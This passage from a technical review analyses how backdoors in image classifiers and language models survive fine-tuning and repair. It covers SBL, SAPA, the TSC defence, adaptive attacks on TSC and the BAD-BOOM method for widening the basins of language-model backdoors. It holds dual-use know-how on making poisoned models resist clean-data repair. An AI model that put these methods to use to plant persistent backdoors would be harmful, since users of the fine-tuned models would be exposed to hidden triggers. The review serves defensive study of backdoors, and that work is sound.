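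At the larger SGD step, SAM alone adds about one point to the conventional model's ASR and the sequence alone adds about 39, but together they add 98, far more than the sum. The ASR hardly changes until the backdoor loss on most images has passed about 0.69, so the larger combined gain need not mean that SAM and the sequence reinforce each other.

Suppose that SAM cuts the backdoor loss's curvature along the repair path from 200 to 50, and that the sequence halves the distance that repair moves the weights, from 0.2 to 0.1. By the second-order estimate, the loss rises by 4 with neither change, by 1 with either one alone, and by 0.25 with both. The target class then has a probability of about 2%, 37% or 78%, respectively. Each change divides the rise in loss by four whether or not the other is present, but only the model with both changes keeps its backdoor on a typical image.

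When the first stage used SAM, the penalty in the second stage made no difference to this backdoor. The ASR was 100% after all four repairs even in the naive version. Without SAM, the choice mattered a great deal:

| Second stage, without SAM | SGD 0.005 | SGD 0.01 | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 93.71% | 23.19% | 42.22% | 2.84% |
| EWC | 96.31% | 40.52% | 80.00% | 6.13% |
| Anchoring | 99.58% | 85.73% | 58.39% | 9.34% |
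| A-GEM | 97.64% | 50.91% | 74.08% | 13.60% |

Anchoring gave by far the best protection against the larger SGD step, although it never uses a triggered image. An attacker can therefore make a backdoor more persistent just by keeping the model's behaviour on clean images stable. On GTSRB, the penalties were again better than the naive version against ordinary fine-tuning and NAD, but FT-SAM again removed most of the backdoor in every case.

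### Why SAM alone stops FT-SAM

FT-SAM takes the gradient of the clean loss at slightly shifted weights. To a first approximation, with plain SAM of radius r, that gradient is

g + r H_c g/‖g‖

where g and H_c are the gradient and Hessian of the clean loss at the current weights. The second term pushes the weights towards flatter ground and is what separates FT-SAM from plain fine-tuning. Its length is at most r times the largest curvature. With a radius of 0.05 and the curvatures that Foret and colleagues measured, it could be as long as 1.2 for an ordinarily trained network but only 0.05 for one trained with SAM.

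This agrees with a theoretical account in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (2024). When training switches from SGD to SAM near the end, the weights escape the sharp minimum within a few steps and settle in a flatter one in the same valley. A conventional backdoored model is in much the same position when a defender starts FT-SAM. A model that the attacker trained with SAM has already moved to a flatter minimum, during training that included triggered images to keep the backdoor in place.

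SAM's effect on the mixed loss should carry over well to the clean loss. If the backdoor loss has no downward curvature and a tenth of the images are triggered, the largest curvature of the clean loss is at most 1.11 times that of the mixed loss. For the backdoor loss, the limit is ten times. Using SAM in the first stage therefore gives a much stronger guarantee against a repair that relies on sharpness in the clean loss than against one that moves the weights for some other reason.

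Pham and colleagues point instead to the large weights of backdoor neurons, which FT-SAM shrinks. If SAM training already keeps those weights small, FT-SAM has less to shrink. The paper does not report weight norms for the four models, so both explanations remain possible.

Neither explains everything in the table. If FT-SAM's extra push is almost gone in a SAM-trained model, FT-SAM should do about as much damage as plain fine-tuning at the same step size. Both used a step size of 0.005 for 50 epochs on the same clean data, yet one left the ASR at 99.99% and the other at 28.60%.

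Perhaps plain fine-tuning moves the weights out of the flat region as it fits the small clean sample, while FT-SAM keeps them there. Clean accuracy is consistent with this, since it fell from 90.20% to 87.59% with plain fine-tuning and rose slightly with FT-SAM. However, *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) reports that networks keep SAM's generalization benefit when training switches from SAM to the ordinary method. Those networks kept training on the same images, though, and a few thousand new images may pull the weights away more strongly.

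The 28.60% figure may also be unreliable, because it conflicts with another experiment in the same paper. The naive second stage is plain fine-tuning of a SAM-trained model, and Pham and colleagues ran it at several step sizes. At a step size of 0.005, the ASR stayed at 100%, even though this stage used twice as many clean images as the defender had and lasted twice as many epochs. The SAM-trained conventional model's accuracy of 90.20% is also odd, because it is lower than the roughly 92% that SAM gave on less data in the first stage of SBL and equals the figure for a first stage without SAM.

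If the 100% figure is correct, step size could explain most of what SAM alone achieves. The SAM-trained model's backdoor would survive both repairs at a step size of 0.005 but not the two at 0.01, SGD and NAD. Pham and colleagues did not run FT-SAM at 0.01, the step size Zhu and colleagues used. Zhu and colleagues also found that too small a radius can leave complex backdoors in place. The result therefore shows that SAM training defeats a fairly mild FT-SAM with the same radius as the attacker's, but a stronger FT-SAM might still remove the backdoor.

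### A flat basin or a small clean gradient

Pham and colleagues evaluated the loss along straight lines in weight space to show that repair leaves SBL models in the backdoor's basin. One line ran from w₀ to w₁, the weights before and after the second stage, and the other from w₁ to the fine-tuned model. Along both lines, the backdoor loss stayed low and the ASR stayed high, while clean loss and accuracy changed little. The conventional model lost its backdoor along the corresponding line.

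These plots measure the backdoor loss on triggered test images, not the mixed loss, and they cover the whole move, not just its start. But each plot shows position as a percentage of the way between two models, from 0% to 100%, regardless of the distance between them. If fine-tuning barely moved the SBL model, the line would look flat even in a narrow basin. Small rises would also be hard to see because the loss axis runs from 0 to 8.

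A second set of plots suggests that the SBL models did move less. At the larger step size, the conventional models began fine-tuning with much larger gradients than the SBL models on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Pham and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can push conventional models further from the backdoored minimum.

A smaller gradient alone could explain the backdoor's survival. In plain gradient descent, a hundred steps of size 0.01 with a gradient of length 1 move the weights by at most 1. If the gradient is a tenth as long, the limit is 0.1. The second-order bound on the rise in the backdoor loss is then a hundred times lower, even if the basin has the same curvature.

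The second stage trains the model on clean images like the defender's, apparently to make the gradients on such images small. SBL may deliberately create the condition that Zhu and colleagues blamed for the failures of ordinary fine-tuning.

The experiments with different step sizes in the second stage support this explanation. All started from a first-stage model with an ASR of 100%. Without a penalty, a second stage with a step size of 0.01 cut the ASR to 7.07%. EWC kept it at 82.09% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.22% to 85.32%. When the second stage used a step size of 0.005 or less, the ASR was 100% both after that stage and after a later repair at 0.01.

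Clean training at 0.01 nearly erases the backdoor from w₀ but leaves it intact at w₁. The length of training probably isn't the reason, since the ASR also stayed at 100% when Pham and colleagues extended fine-tuning of the SBL models to 200 epochs. The second stage must have changed how the model responds to fine-tuning, although its objective includes no triggered images and doesn't reward flatness. A likely explanation is that small steps lead to a nearby point with low clean loss that is still inside the backdoor's basin. There, the clean gradient is so small that even a large step size moves the weights only a short distance. Large steps from w₀ can carry the weights out of the basin before they settle.

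SAM also helps protect the backdoor, because without it the sequence did not fully withstand the larger step. *An Adaptive Policy to Employ Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) reports that networks trained with SAM have much smaller gradients on small batches of training images than ordinarily trained ones. SAM could therefore protect the backdoor by making the basin flatter, by shortening the moves within it, or both. The gradient plots do not separate SAM's effect on the gradients from that of the second stage, because they compare conventional training with SBL as a whole.

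A backdoor may also survive because of the directions in weight space on which it depends. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, cite Pham and colleagues in arguing that a stealthy backdoor must depend mostly on directions in which the clean loss is flat, because otherwise it would harm clean accuracy and someone would notice. Their argument concerns the clean loss, whereas the SBL attacker applies SAM to the mixed loss. The line plots for conventional models show one direction along which the clean loss stays flat while the backdoor loss rises. If the backdoor depends on many such directions, clean gradients will have little effect on it, even where the backdoor loss is steep.

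The experiments are good evidence that ordinary repair leaves SBL models in a region where the backdoor loss is low. They are weaker evidence that this region is unusually wide, because Pham and colleagues do not report how far any model's weights moved.

### The Taylor argument

In the appendix, Pham and colleagues derive two bounds on the mixed loss L_m to explain why SBL works. The first covers the second stage of training:

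L_m(w₁) − L_m(w₀) ≤ ½ λ₀ ‖w₁ − w₀‖²

Here λ₀ is the largest Hessian eigenvalue at w₀. The bound has no gradient term, which is reasonable because the first stage trained the model on the mixed loss and should have ended near a minimum. Pham and colleagues argue that the right-hand side is tiny because small steps keep the weights close to w₀ and SAM makes λ₀ close to zero.

They assume the second of these without measuring it. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a Hessian eigenvalue or trace for any model. SAM usually lowers λmax, but Foret and colleagues still measured a λmax of 1.0 after SAM training, though on a different network without a backdoor. With that curvature, moving the weights a distance of about 1.2 could raise the loss by 0.69. Whether a λmax of 1.0 counts as close to zero therefore depends on how far the weights move. Mirzadeh and colleagues warn that controlling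 curvature may not be enough if the distance is not controlled too.

Measuring the eigenvalue is practical even for language models. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies the same kind of bound to models that learn safety tasks and other skills in sequence. It estimates the largest eigenvalue from 50 training examples by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian without storing the full matrix. It also uses training losses and the size of the gradient updates to check that training on the first task ended near a minimum.

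The second bound covers the defender's repair, which moves the weights from w₁ to w_F:

L_m(w_F) − L_m(w₁) ≤ ½ λ₁ ‖w_F − w₁‖²

This one also leaves out the gradient, but w₁ comes from training on clean images, so the mixed loss need not have a minimum there. If the clean gradient is zero at w₁, the gradient of the mixed loss is p times the backdoor gradient, where p is the share of triggered images. The missing term therefore describes how repair changes the backdoor loss at first order. The eigenvalue λ₁ is a further assumption, since SAM flattened the loss around w₀ and the second stage trained without SAM.

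The missing term can be larger than the one that remains. Suppose the mixed loss has a minimum at w₀ and a curvature of 20 along some direction. The second stage moves the weights by 0.1 in that direction, and repair moves them another 0.1. The bound for the repair gives ½ × 20 × 0.1² = 0.1, but the actual rise is ½ × 20 × (0.2² − 0.1²) = 0.3 because the gradient was not zero when the repair began. The two moves may well point in similar directions, since both reduce the clean loss on similar images.

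In this simple picture, the second stage uses up part of the distance to the edge of the basin. It can protect the backdoor only by shortening the later move or by reaching a point where the backdoor loss behaves differently. Pham and colleagues mention the first possibility, arguing that clean gradients will be small after the second stage. The gradient plots give some support to this claim, but not to the assumption about λ₁.

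The missing gradient may be small in practice, because the line plots show a low backdoor loss at w₁ and a confident backdoor has a small gradient. However, this is an observation about these models and does not follow from how SBL trains them.

Two later analyses of backdoors under clean fine-tuning keep the gradient term. For one plain step of size η along the clean gradient g_c, the change in the backdoor loss is approximately

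−η g_b·g_c + ½ η² g_cᵀ H_b g_c

where g_b and H_b are the gradient and Hessian of the backdoor loss. *BadCLIP++* (2026), which concerns models that match images with text, includes both curvature and the angle between the two gradients in its bound. If the angle is less than 90 degrees and the step is small enough, clean training does not raise the backdoor loss. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, use a first-order analysis for software-writing agents. They found that backdoors survived clean fine-tuning more often when they were stronger to begin with and when their gradients were more compatible with those of the clean task.

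Both terms in the formula contain the clean gradient g_c, so when g_c is close to zero, a fine-tuning step leaves the backdoor almost unchanged, regardless of the angle between the gradients or the sharpness of the backdoor loss.

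## Repair through a permuted copy, and a common test of both attacks

If a backdoored model has almost no clean gradient, a defender needs another way to move its weights. In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng and colleagues propose Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC). Like mode connectivity repair (MCR), TSC trains a curve of low clean loss between two models and keeps a model from a point on that curve, but it gets the second model differently. Peng and colleagues also tested TSC and seven older repairs against SBL, SAPA and a range of conventional backdoors, using the same models and clean images for every repair.

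### Why MCR fails with a fine-tuned copy

A defender with only one backdoored model usually fine-tunes a copy to serve as the other end of the curve. Peng and colleagues plotted the backdoor loss along such a curve for a CIFAR-10 model with a faint trigger that differs from image to image. The original and the fine-tuned copy were in the same basin, and the loss stayed low along the whole curve between them. MCR lowered the ASR only from 94.91% to 92.06%.

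This is expected from how MCR trains the curve. The adjustable point θ starts halfway between the two ends. If the ends are close together, the clean loss is already low everywhere between them, so the gradient is small and θ hardly moves. These tests use t = 0.4, where the repaired model is 36% original, 48% θ and 16% copy. With θ still at the midpoint, that is 60% original and 40% copy. The repair then undoes more than half of the fine-tuning, which had not removed the backdoor even when applied in full.

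### Reordering the neurons

TSC replaces the fine-tuned copy with one whose neurons are in a different order. For example, a network with one input x and two ReLU neurons has the output b₁·max(0, a₁x) + b₂·max(0, a₂x).

| Network | a₁, a₂ | b₁, b₂ | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1 | 1, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Neurons swapped | −1, 2 | 3, 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Halfway between | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |

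The first two networks compute the same function for every x, but they have different weights, and the network halfway between them in weight space computes a different function. If x = 1 is a clean input and x = −1 a triggered one, averaging removes the backdoor and preserves the clean output. This depends on the numbers chosen: if the two inputs swapped roles, averaging would keep the backdoor and ruin the clean output. Training on clean data favors the clean output, since it can restore that output but provides no training signal to restore the backdoor.

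A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) points out that ordinary training can reach any of these orderings, because reordering the neurons before training reorders the finished network in the same way. Separately trained networks therefore tend to have mismatched neurons, and according to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), allowing for such symmetries often removes the high loss on the straight line between the networks. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) matched the neurons of large ResNets and found no rise in loss along that line, though the method worked less well on thin networks. TSC instead creates a mismatch deliberately.

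Peng and colleagues describe the reordered copy as lying in a different basin, which is true in the sense that the straight line between the models crosses high loss. A curve of low loss may still connect them. In the two-layer linear case in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, a reordering takes the network to the other connected piece of the zero-loss weights if it has a negative determinant, meaning an odd number of swaps, and otherwise leaves it in the same piece. TSC can work in either case, as long as the curve the defender finds has a high backdoor loss.

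### Two curves, three times over

The defender runs clean images through the model and records how strongly each neuron responds. A standard matching algorithm then reorders the neurons in each layer of a copy so that they differ as much as possible from the original's neurons in the same positions. The defender trains a curve between the original and this copy on clean data, and takes the model at t = 0.4. In the plotted example, the backdoor loss rose sharply along the curve, but the clean loss rose too, so the model at t = 0.4 is not yet usable.

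The second stage recovers the accuracy. The defender reorders the damaged model's neurons to match the original's as closely as possible, trains another curve from the original to the reordered model, and again takes the point at t = 0.4. The backdoor loss rises more gradually along this curve than along the first, and the clean loss is lower.

One round did not remove the backdoor in the example, so TSC lightly fine-tunes the result and repeats both stages, for three rounds in all. When 10% of the training images carried the trigger, fewer rounds were enough to stop several attacks. When only 1% carried it, stopping all the attacks took three rounds.

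The first stage may work like *Selective Amnesia*, which trains on random wrong labels to create a large clean loss. Mixing mismatched neurons does the same. This gives training a large gradient to follow as it rebuilds the network's ordinary behaviour from images without the trigger. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for example by damaging the weights in some other way and retraining for equally long.

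TSC trains for much longer than MCR or FT-SAM. It makes 200 passes through the clean data for each of its six curves, or 1,200 in total, while MCR makes 200 and FT-SAM makes 100. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 1,200 passes process as many images as 60 passes through the full training set, and the original model was trained for 100. The tests do not include MCR repeated for three rounds, so they cannot separate the benefit of reordering from that of the extra training.

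### What the theorem bounds

Peng and colleagues support the method with a theorem about curves from a network A to two others, B and C. The theorem assumes that B's activations are at least as close to A's as C's are in every layer, that B and C have weights of the same overall size in each layer, and that the two curves bend by the same amount. The loss and the neurons' responses must also be Lipschitz, meaning that they change at most in proportion to the change in their inputs. The theorem gives an upper limit on the average loss along each curve, and the limit for the curve to C is at least as high as the limit for the curve to B. In the method, a misaligned copy plays the role of C.

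The first layer shows where the limits come from. At a point t on the curve, this layer's output on an input x differs from A's by at most

tM + 2t(1 − t)‖V‖‖x‖

where M is the distance between the two end networks' outputs at that layer, and V is the curve's bend in that layer's weights. At t = 0.4, raising M from 1 to 10 raises the limit by 3.6. The real difference may not rise at all, since the bend can cancel much of the difference between the ends.

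A higher upper limit on the backdoor loss does not mean a higher backdoor loss, since a loss of 0.01 is consistent with a limit of 0.1 or of 5. Any number above an upper limit is also an upper limit, so the existence of a higher limit shows little by itself. The theorem adds that the same formula gives both limits. The formula also applies to the clean loss, which is why TSC needs a second stage. Training produces the bends and does nothing to keep them the same size. The evidence that TSC raises the backdoor loss is therefore experimental.

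### SBL and SAPA under the same repairs

Peng and colleagues gave every repair method 5% of the clean training images. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18. They poisoned 5% of the training images for the first four attacks and 1% for SAPA, which chooses its altered images by the backdoor loss at the worst nearby weights. BadNets here uses a white square as its trigger. Both SBL models use elastic weight consolidation in the second training stage.

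| Repair | BadNets | SBL-BadNets | Blended | SBL-Blended | SAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.74% | 93.48% | 99.61% | 97.67% | 99.97% |
| MCR | 7.62% | 91.82% | 99.01% | 99.61% | 100% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 0.02% | 51.63% | 18.76% | 20.48% | 92.68% |
| Fine-pruning | 1.17% | 1.13% | 49.47% | 79.74% | 92.22% |
| FT-SAM | 3.50% | 60.03% | 29.59% | 77.90% | 79.80% |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.01% | 0.59% | 99.61% | 97.67% | 2.14% |
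| I-BAU | 0.92% | 27.06% | 34.86% | 57.41% | 15.17% |
| SAU | 1.74% | 0.60% | 7.74% | 11.53% | 1.96% |
| TSC | 1.90% | 1.12% | 10.53% | 8.94% | 7.41% |

For BadNets, SBL made a large difference against MCR, adversarial pruning and FT-SAM. The difference for MCR and FT-SAM also appeared at other poisoning rates. With 10%, 5% and 1% of images poisoned, FT-SAM left SBL-BadNets at 89.13%, 60.03% and 59.58%, but never left plain BadNets above 3.5%. The pruning results varied much more, so any single pruning figure is a poor guide. At the same three rates, fine-pruning left SBL-BadNets at 91.07%, 1.13% and 31.77%, and adversarial pruning left it at 0%, 51.63% and 81.48%.

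Pham and colleagues had reported an ASR of 100% after FT-SAM at the 5% rate. The common test ran FT-SAM with twice the step size, twice as many passes and four times the radius, which fits the suspicion that the test by Pham and colleagues was too mild. The attacks may also differ. Peng and colleagues mention elastic weight consolidation in their account of SBL but not SAM, so it is unclear whether their first stage optimized for flatness, and they did not measure curvature. The comparison shows how well backdoors trained in sequence survive, but not how much flatness contributed.

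At a poisoning rate of 5%, SAPA still had an ASR of 100% after MCR and 41.88% after fine-pruning. Against FT-SAM and adversarial pruning, it persisted only at lower poisoning rates. Its ASR after FT-SAM was 8.40% at a poisoning rate of 5% but 82.02% at 0.5%. After adversarial pruning, it was 1.14% and 81.52% at the same two rates. Blended, a conventional backdoor, showed the same tendency less strongly. Its ASR after FT-SAM rose from 11.38% to 29.59% and then 49.36% as the poisoning rate fell from 10% to 5% and then 1%. So part of SAPA's persistence at low rates may not come from its sharpness-aware objective.

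The results on traffic signs look very different, but they are hard to trust. FT-SAM apparently removed SBL-BadNets almost completely at every poisoning rate, whereas Pham and colleagues found an ASR of 100% on the same dataset. The I-BAU and SAU results for SBL and SAPA are identical to the last digit at every rate, which suggests an error in the table. The SBL models also began with a clean accuracy of about 89%, roughly nine points below the original ones.

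### Repairs that search for the trigger

Three of the repairs in the table search for harmful changes to images as well as changing the model's weights. Neural Cleanse searches, class by class, for the smallest pattern that sends clean images to that class. If one pattern is suspiciously small, it trains the model to ignore that pattern. I-BAU alternates between finding one perturbation that raises the loss on many clean images and training the model to label the perturbed images correctly. SAU finds image changes that fool both the backdoored model and the model under repair, then trains the model under repair to stop responding to them as the backdoored model does.

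If the search finds something that sets off the backdoor, the defender no longer depends on clean gradients. Take a triggered image and two classes, as in the earlier analysis of curvature. Let s be the probability the model gives the attacker's target class, and let z be that class's score minus the true class's score. The gradient of the backdoor loss is −(1 − s)∇z, and the gradient of the loss under the true label is s∇z. At s = 0.99, the true-label gradient is 99 times as large as the backdoor gradient.

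The confidence that makes a backdoor's loss look flat therefore produces a large gradient once training includes triggered images with their true labels. The weights still have further to move in a wide basin, but training keeps pushing them until the predicted label changes. FT-SAM and MCR do not get this push because the clean images they use already have a low loss.

This would explain why Neural Cleanse removed SBL-BadNets and SAPA, two attacks that survived most repairs based on clean data alone. Both use a small visible patch, the kind of trigger Neural Cleanse is designed to find. SBL changes how the attacker trains the weights but not the trigger.

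Defenses that search for a trigger also failed in some cases. At the 5% poisoning rate, Neural Cleanse did not flag either blended-image model, so it did not repair them. It probably missed them because it looks for a small pattern, and the blended picture covers the whole image. I-BAU left more than a quarter of the SBL-BadNets attacks working. SAU came closest to TSC, but it was unstable. Against plain BadNets at 1% poisoning, it cut clean accuracy from 93.14% to 65.38%, and on traffic signs from 98.39% to 10.30%.

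Without searching for the trigger, TSC brought the ASR of every attack below 15% on all three image datasets. Peng and colleagues count a defence as successful below that level. They chose t and the number of rounds by testing on CIFAR-10 against twelve attacks, including SBL and SAPA, and measuring the ASR, which a defender could not have done. But the same settings also worked on ImageNet100, which has larger photographs in a hundred classes, so TSC's success is less likely to be a product of tuning.

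### Conventional backdoors that survive anyway

Ordinary backdoors can survive repair without being trained for persistence. The BadNets columns alone suggest that repair removes them, but plain Blended, which used neither SAM nor a second training stage, kept an ASR of 99.01% after MCR. Six of the nine conventional attacks tested at the 5% rate still succeeded more than 90% of the time after MCR.

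Even the low figure for plain BadNets depends on the network. MCR left it at 7.62% on PreAct-ResNet18, but at 55.21% on VGG19-BN and 70.16% on Inception-v3. The pattern was reversed for a backdoor with a different trigger for every image, which had 95.49% on PreAct-ResNet18, 5.44% on VGG19-BN and 1.42% on Inception-v3. A backdoor's survival of MCR with a fine-tuned copy is therefore weak evidence that an attacker has flattened the loss basin.

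On ImageNet100, plain Blended survived about as well as its SBL version. These are the ASRs after repair, at two poisoning rates:

| Repair | Blended, 0.5% | SBL-Blended, 0.5% | Blended, 1% | SBL-Blended, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCR | 94.97% | 92.63% | 97.58% | 95.78% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 93.27% | 97.05% | 97.70% | 99.15% |
| Fine-pruning | 63.25% | 89.29% | 69.21% | 68.24% |
| FT-SAM | 75.43% | 89.07% | 82.00% | 92.69% |
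| I-BAU | 62.34% | 37.35% | 61.25% | 20.30% |
| SAU | 3.72% | 14.87% | 0.53% | 39.29% |
| TSC | 12.63% | 7.18% | 6.35% | 8.87% |

SBL raised the ASR after FT-SAM by 11 to 14 points, and after SAU by more at the higher rate. After I-BAU, its ASR was lower than the plain attack's, by 25 points at one rate and 41 at the other. With BadNets, SBL again raised the ASR after FT-SAM, from 9.45% to 40.71% at the lower rate, but plain BadNets still had an ASR of 99.66% after MCR.

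The two kinds of model also differed in clean accuracy. At the lower rate, SBL-Blended started at 72.52% and plain Blended at 84.44%. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect from the architecture might reject the SBL model for that reason alone. FT-SAM raised the SBL model's accuracy to 83.84% but still left its ASR at 89.07%. This model presumably had a sizeable clean gradient when the repair began. If so, a lack of movement cannot fully explain why its backdoor survived.

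### The cost in clean accuracy

The same gap in starting accuracy makes it hard to tell how much repair harms accuracy. At the lower rate, TSC lowered the plain Blended model's accuracy on ImageNet100 from 84.44% to 76.58% and raised the SBL-Blended model's from 72.52% to 79.42%. Because the SBL-Blended model started lower, its gain doesn't show that removing the SBL backdoor improves a model.

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) show in *TARE* how such gains arise. They ran each repair on a backdoored model and on a twin trained the same way but with too few poisoned images to install a backdoor. Some standard attack configurations never reduce the step size during training, which leaves the model with low accuracy before repair. For one of these attacks, three repairs based on fine-tuning raised the twin's accuracy by 1.84 points on average. When the twin was trained with a normal step-size schedule,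 the same repairs lowered its accuracy by 0.78 points, so the gain came from unfinished training, not from removing a backdoor.

A better measure of TSC's cost is its effect on models without a backdoor, which Peng and colleagues also report:

| Repair | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.12% | 99.20% | 84.32% |
| TSC | 91.12% | 98.31% | 81.44% |
| FT-SAM | 91.32% | 98.04% | 82.90% |
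| SAU | 89.97% | 96.84% | 76.93% |
| I-BAU | 87.47% | 95.40% | 77.10% |

TSC lowers accuracy by one to three points here, about as much as FT-SAM. The CIFAR-10 drops for I-BAU and SAU, 5.65 and 3.15 points, are close to the 5.70 and 2.70 that Xu and colleagues found with their twins. TSC lowered accuracy more on backdoored ImageNet100 models, with a drop of nine points for Blended at the 1% rate.

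Accuracy can fall much further when the clean data differ from the original training data. Peng and colleagues backdoored CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and repaired it with about 120,000 captioned photographs. They then tested it on classifying CIFAR-10 images without further training. TSC lowered the ASR from 99.39% to 1.28%, while MCR left it at 99.10%. But accuracy fell from 69.95% to 41.59% after TSC, compared with 62.51% after MCR. The group suspects that the model lost features that were missing from the photographs.

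### An attacker who expects TSC

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% consider an attacker who adapts to the defence. Peng and colleagues consider an attacker who makes a misaligned copy of the backdoored model, as a TSC defender would, and trains a curve between the two on a mixture of clean and triggered images. Training also changes the two end models. The attacker then releases one of them, hoping that the defender's curve will pass through the same region.

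The attacker's half of the plan worked. In the plotted example, the backdoor loss was low along the attacker's curve, even though training had started from deliberately mismatched ends. This illustrates the gap in the theorem, because the loss was low even though its upper limit was high.

The defender's curve avoided the region the attacker had prepared. Across eight attacks adapted in this way, TSC lowered the ASR to between 1.59% and 7.26% on CIFAR-10, and to between 0.23% and 9.61% on ImageNet100. Peng and colleagues credit the use of clean images alone for steering the curve away from that region. The defender's reordering may also differ from the attacker's, because many orderings misalign the neurons equally well. Zhao and colleagues had seen much the same result when their attacker prepared for MCR.

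The adapted attack may be weak. On CIFAR-10, adapted Blended had an ASR of 7.26% after TSC, lower than the 10.53% of the ordinary version, so the adaptation did not appear to help. The adaptation covers only the first of TSC's two curves, and the attacker never trains against a curve fitted to clean data. SBL makes a backdoor resistant to fine-tuning by simulating fine-tuning during training. An attacker could try the same with TSC, running its clean-data rounds and adjusting the released weights until the backdoor survives them, though this would take much more computation. The group did not test such an attack or combine its adapted attack with SBL or SAPA.

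## Backdoor basins in language models

Most people who fine-tune a language model download an open model and train it on examples of their own task, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They aren't trying to repair the model and don't know whether it contains a backdoor. The attacker usually doesn't know the task in advance. SBL can make the clean gradient small because its second stage uses images like the defender's, but a new task can produce large gradients whatever the attacker did to prepare. Large gradients move the weights, and the backdoor survives only if its loss stays low along the path they take.

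In *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) observe that many language-model backdoors do not survive supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They attribute this to the shape of the loss around the poisoned weights and propose an attack, BAD-BOOM, that widens the low-loss basin around those weights.

### A map of the loss around a poisoned model

The team started from the weights w of a poisoned model and chose two perpendicular directions in weight space, u and v. They then evaluated the backdoor objective at points

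w + a·u + b·v

for a range of distances a and b. The result is a map with the poisoned model at its centre. On this picture, SFT is a drift away from the centre, and the backdoor fails when the drift crosses the edge of the low-loss region. Conventional poisoning often produced a narrow, sharp basin, and the team concludes that even modest drift can carry a model out of it. The abstract gives no figure for the width of the basin or the length of the drift.

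How much such a map explains depends on its directions. If u points from the poisoned model to the fine-tuned one, the map contains both models and the straight line between them. Pham and colleagues measured the loss along that line for image classifiers. If u and v are random, almost none of the real drift lies in the plane of the map. For a model with a billion weights, that plane contains on average two billionths of the squared length of any given move. The conference slides describe the directions as orthogonal but leave unclear whether one of them follows the actual drift.

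A narrow basin would also be surprising along random directions, because the curvature along them is averaged over all the weights. For the loss to rise by 0.69 over a distance of 1 in a random direction, a model with a billion weights would need a Hessian trace of about 1.4 billion, whereas a curvature of 1.4 along a single steep direction would be enough to produce the same rise.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found this kind of contrast for ordinary abilities. Under random changes to the weights, a language model's performance stays nearly constant over a large region and collapses outside it, and larger models tolerate larger changes. In the worst directions, however, the loss consistently rises sharply. They argue that harmless fine-tuning should preserve earlier abilities as long as it stays inside the basin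 for those abilities, and they prove that the size of the basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues studied abilities such as coding and mathematics, not backdoors. If their account also applies to backdoors, the failures that Zhao, Xie and colleagues observed have two possible explanations. The backdoor's basin could be much narrower than those of ordinary abilities, or SFT could move the weights in directions where the backdoor's basin is steep. A map that includes the real drift would help to distinguish these explanations, especially alongside a map in random directions of the same length.

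It is also unclear which loss the map shows. The slides define the backdoor objective as the mixed loss, computed on both clean and triggered examples, so a rise in it could come partly from clean prompts. But the abstract also describes the basin as a region of high ASR, and ASR depends only on triggered prompts.

The same loss can mean different things for a classifier and a language model, because a classifier produces one label while a language model produces a whole response, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the average loss is 0.1 per token, each token of the attacker's response has a probability of about 90%. A model that always picks the most likely token will still produce the response, but one that samples tokens according to their probabilities will produce all of a 20-token response only about 14% of the time. The edge of the high-ASR region therefore depends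 on both the weights and how the model chooses tokens.

### Weighting the perturbation by Fisher information

Zhao, Xie and colleagues argue that plain SAM, which should widen a narrow basin, is too weak for models of this size. SAM limits only the total length of its perturbation and treats all weights alike. They say a backdoor typically depends on a small, very sensitive part of weight space, so too little of the perturbation reaches it in a model with a billion weights.

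Suppose 1,000 weights out of a billion carry the backdoor, and their gradients are ten times as large as those of the other weights. SAM's perturbation follows the gradient, but because the other weights are so numerous, the part along the backdoor weights is only about 1% of the total length. With a radius of 0.05, that part is 0.0005 long. Even a curvature of 600 along it would raise the loss by less than 0.0001, so training would do very little to reduce that curvature.

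BAD-BOOM gives sensitive weights a larger share. It measures sensitivity with Fisher information, which grows with the square of a weight's gradient. The sphere of allowed perturbations becomes an ellipsoid, stretched along the sensitive weights. A simple constraint of this kind is

Σ dᵢ²/fᵢ ≤ r²

where dᵢ is the change to weight i and fᵢ is its Fisher information. In the example, if f is 100 times as large for the backdoor weights, their part of the perturbation grows from 1% of the total length to about 71%. For a perturbation of the same total length, 0.05, the curvature of 600 now adds about 0.38 to the loss, and training can respond to it.

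Elastic weight consolidation protects sensitive weights from change, whereas BAD-BOOM perturbs them more than other weights, so that training finds values at which such changes do little harm. BAD-BOOM is closer to FT-SAM, which also varies the perturbation across weights but bases it on each weight's size.

The argument against plain SAM assumes that the gradient is spread thinly over many weights unrelated to the backdoor. If the gradient came mainly from triggered prompts and was concentrated in a few weights, SAM's perturbation would already fall mostly on those weights. Model size is also not the only possible reason for SAM's weakness. In Pham and colleagues' image experiments, SAM without a second training stage did little to protect the backdoor from ordinary fine-tuning, though the network had only about 11 million weights.

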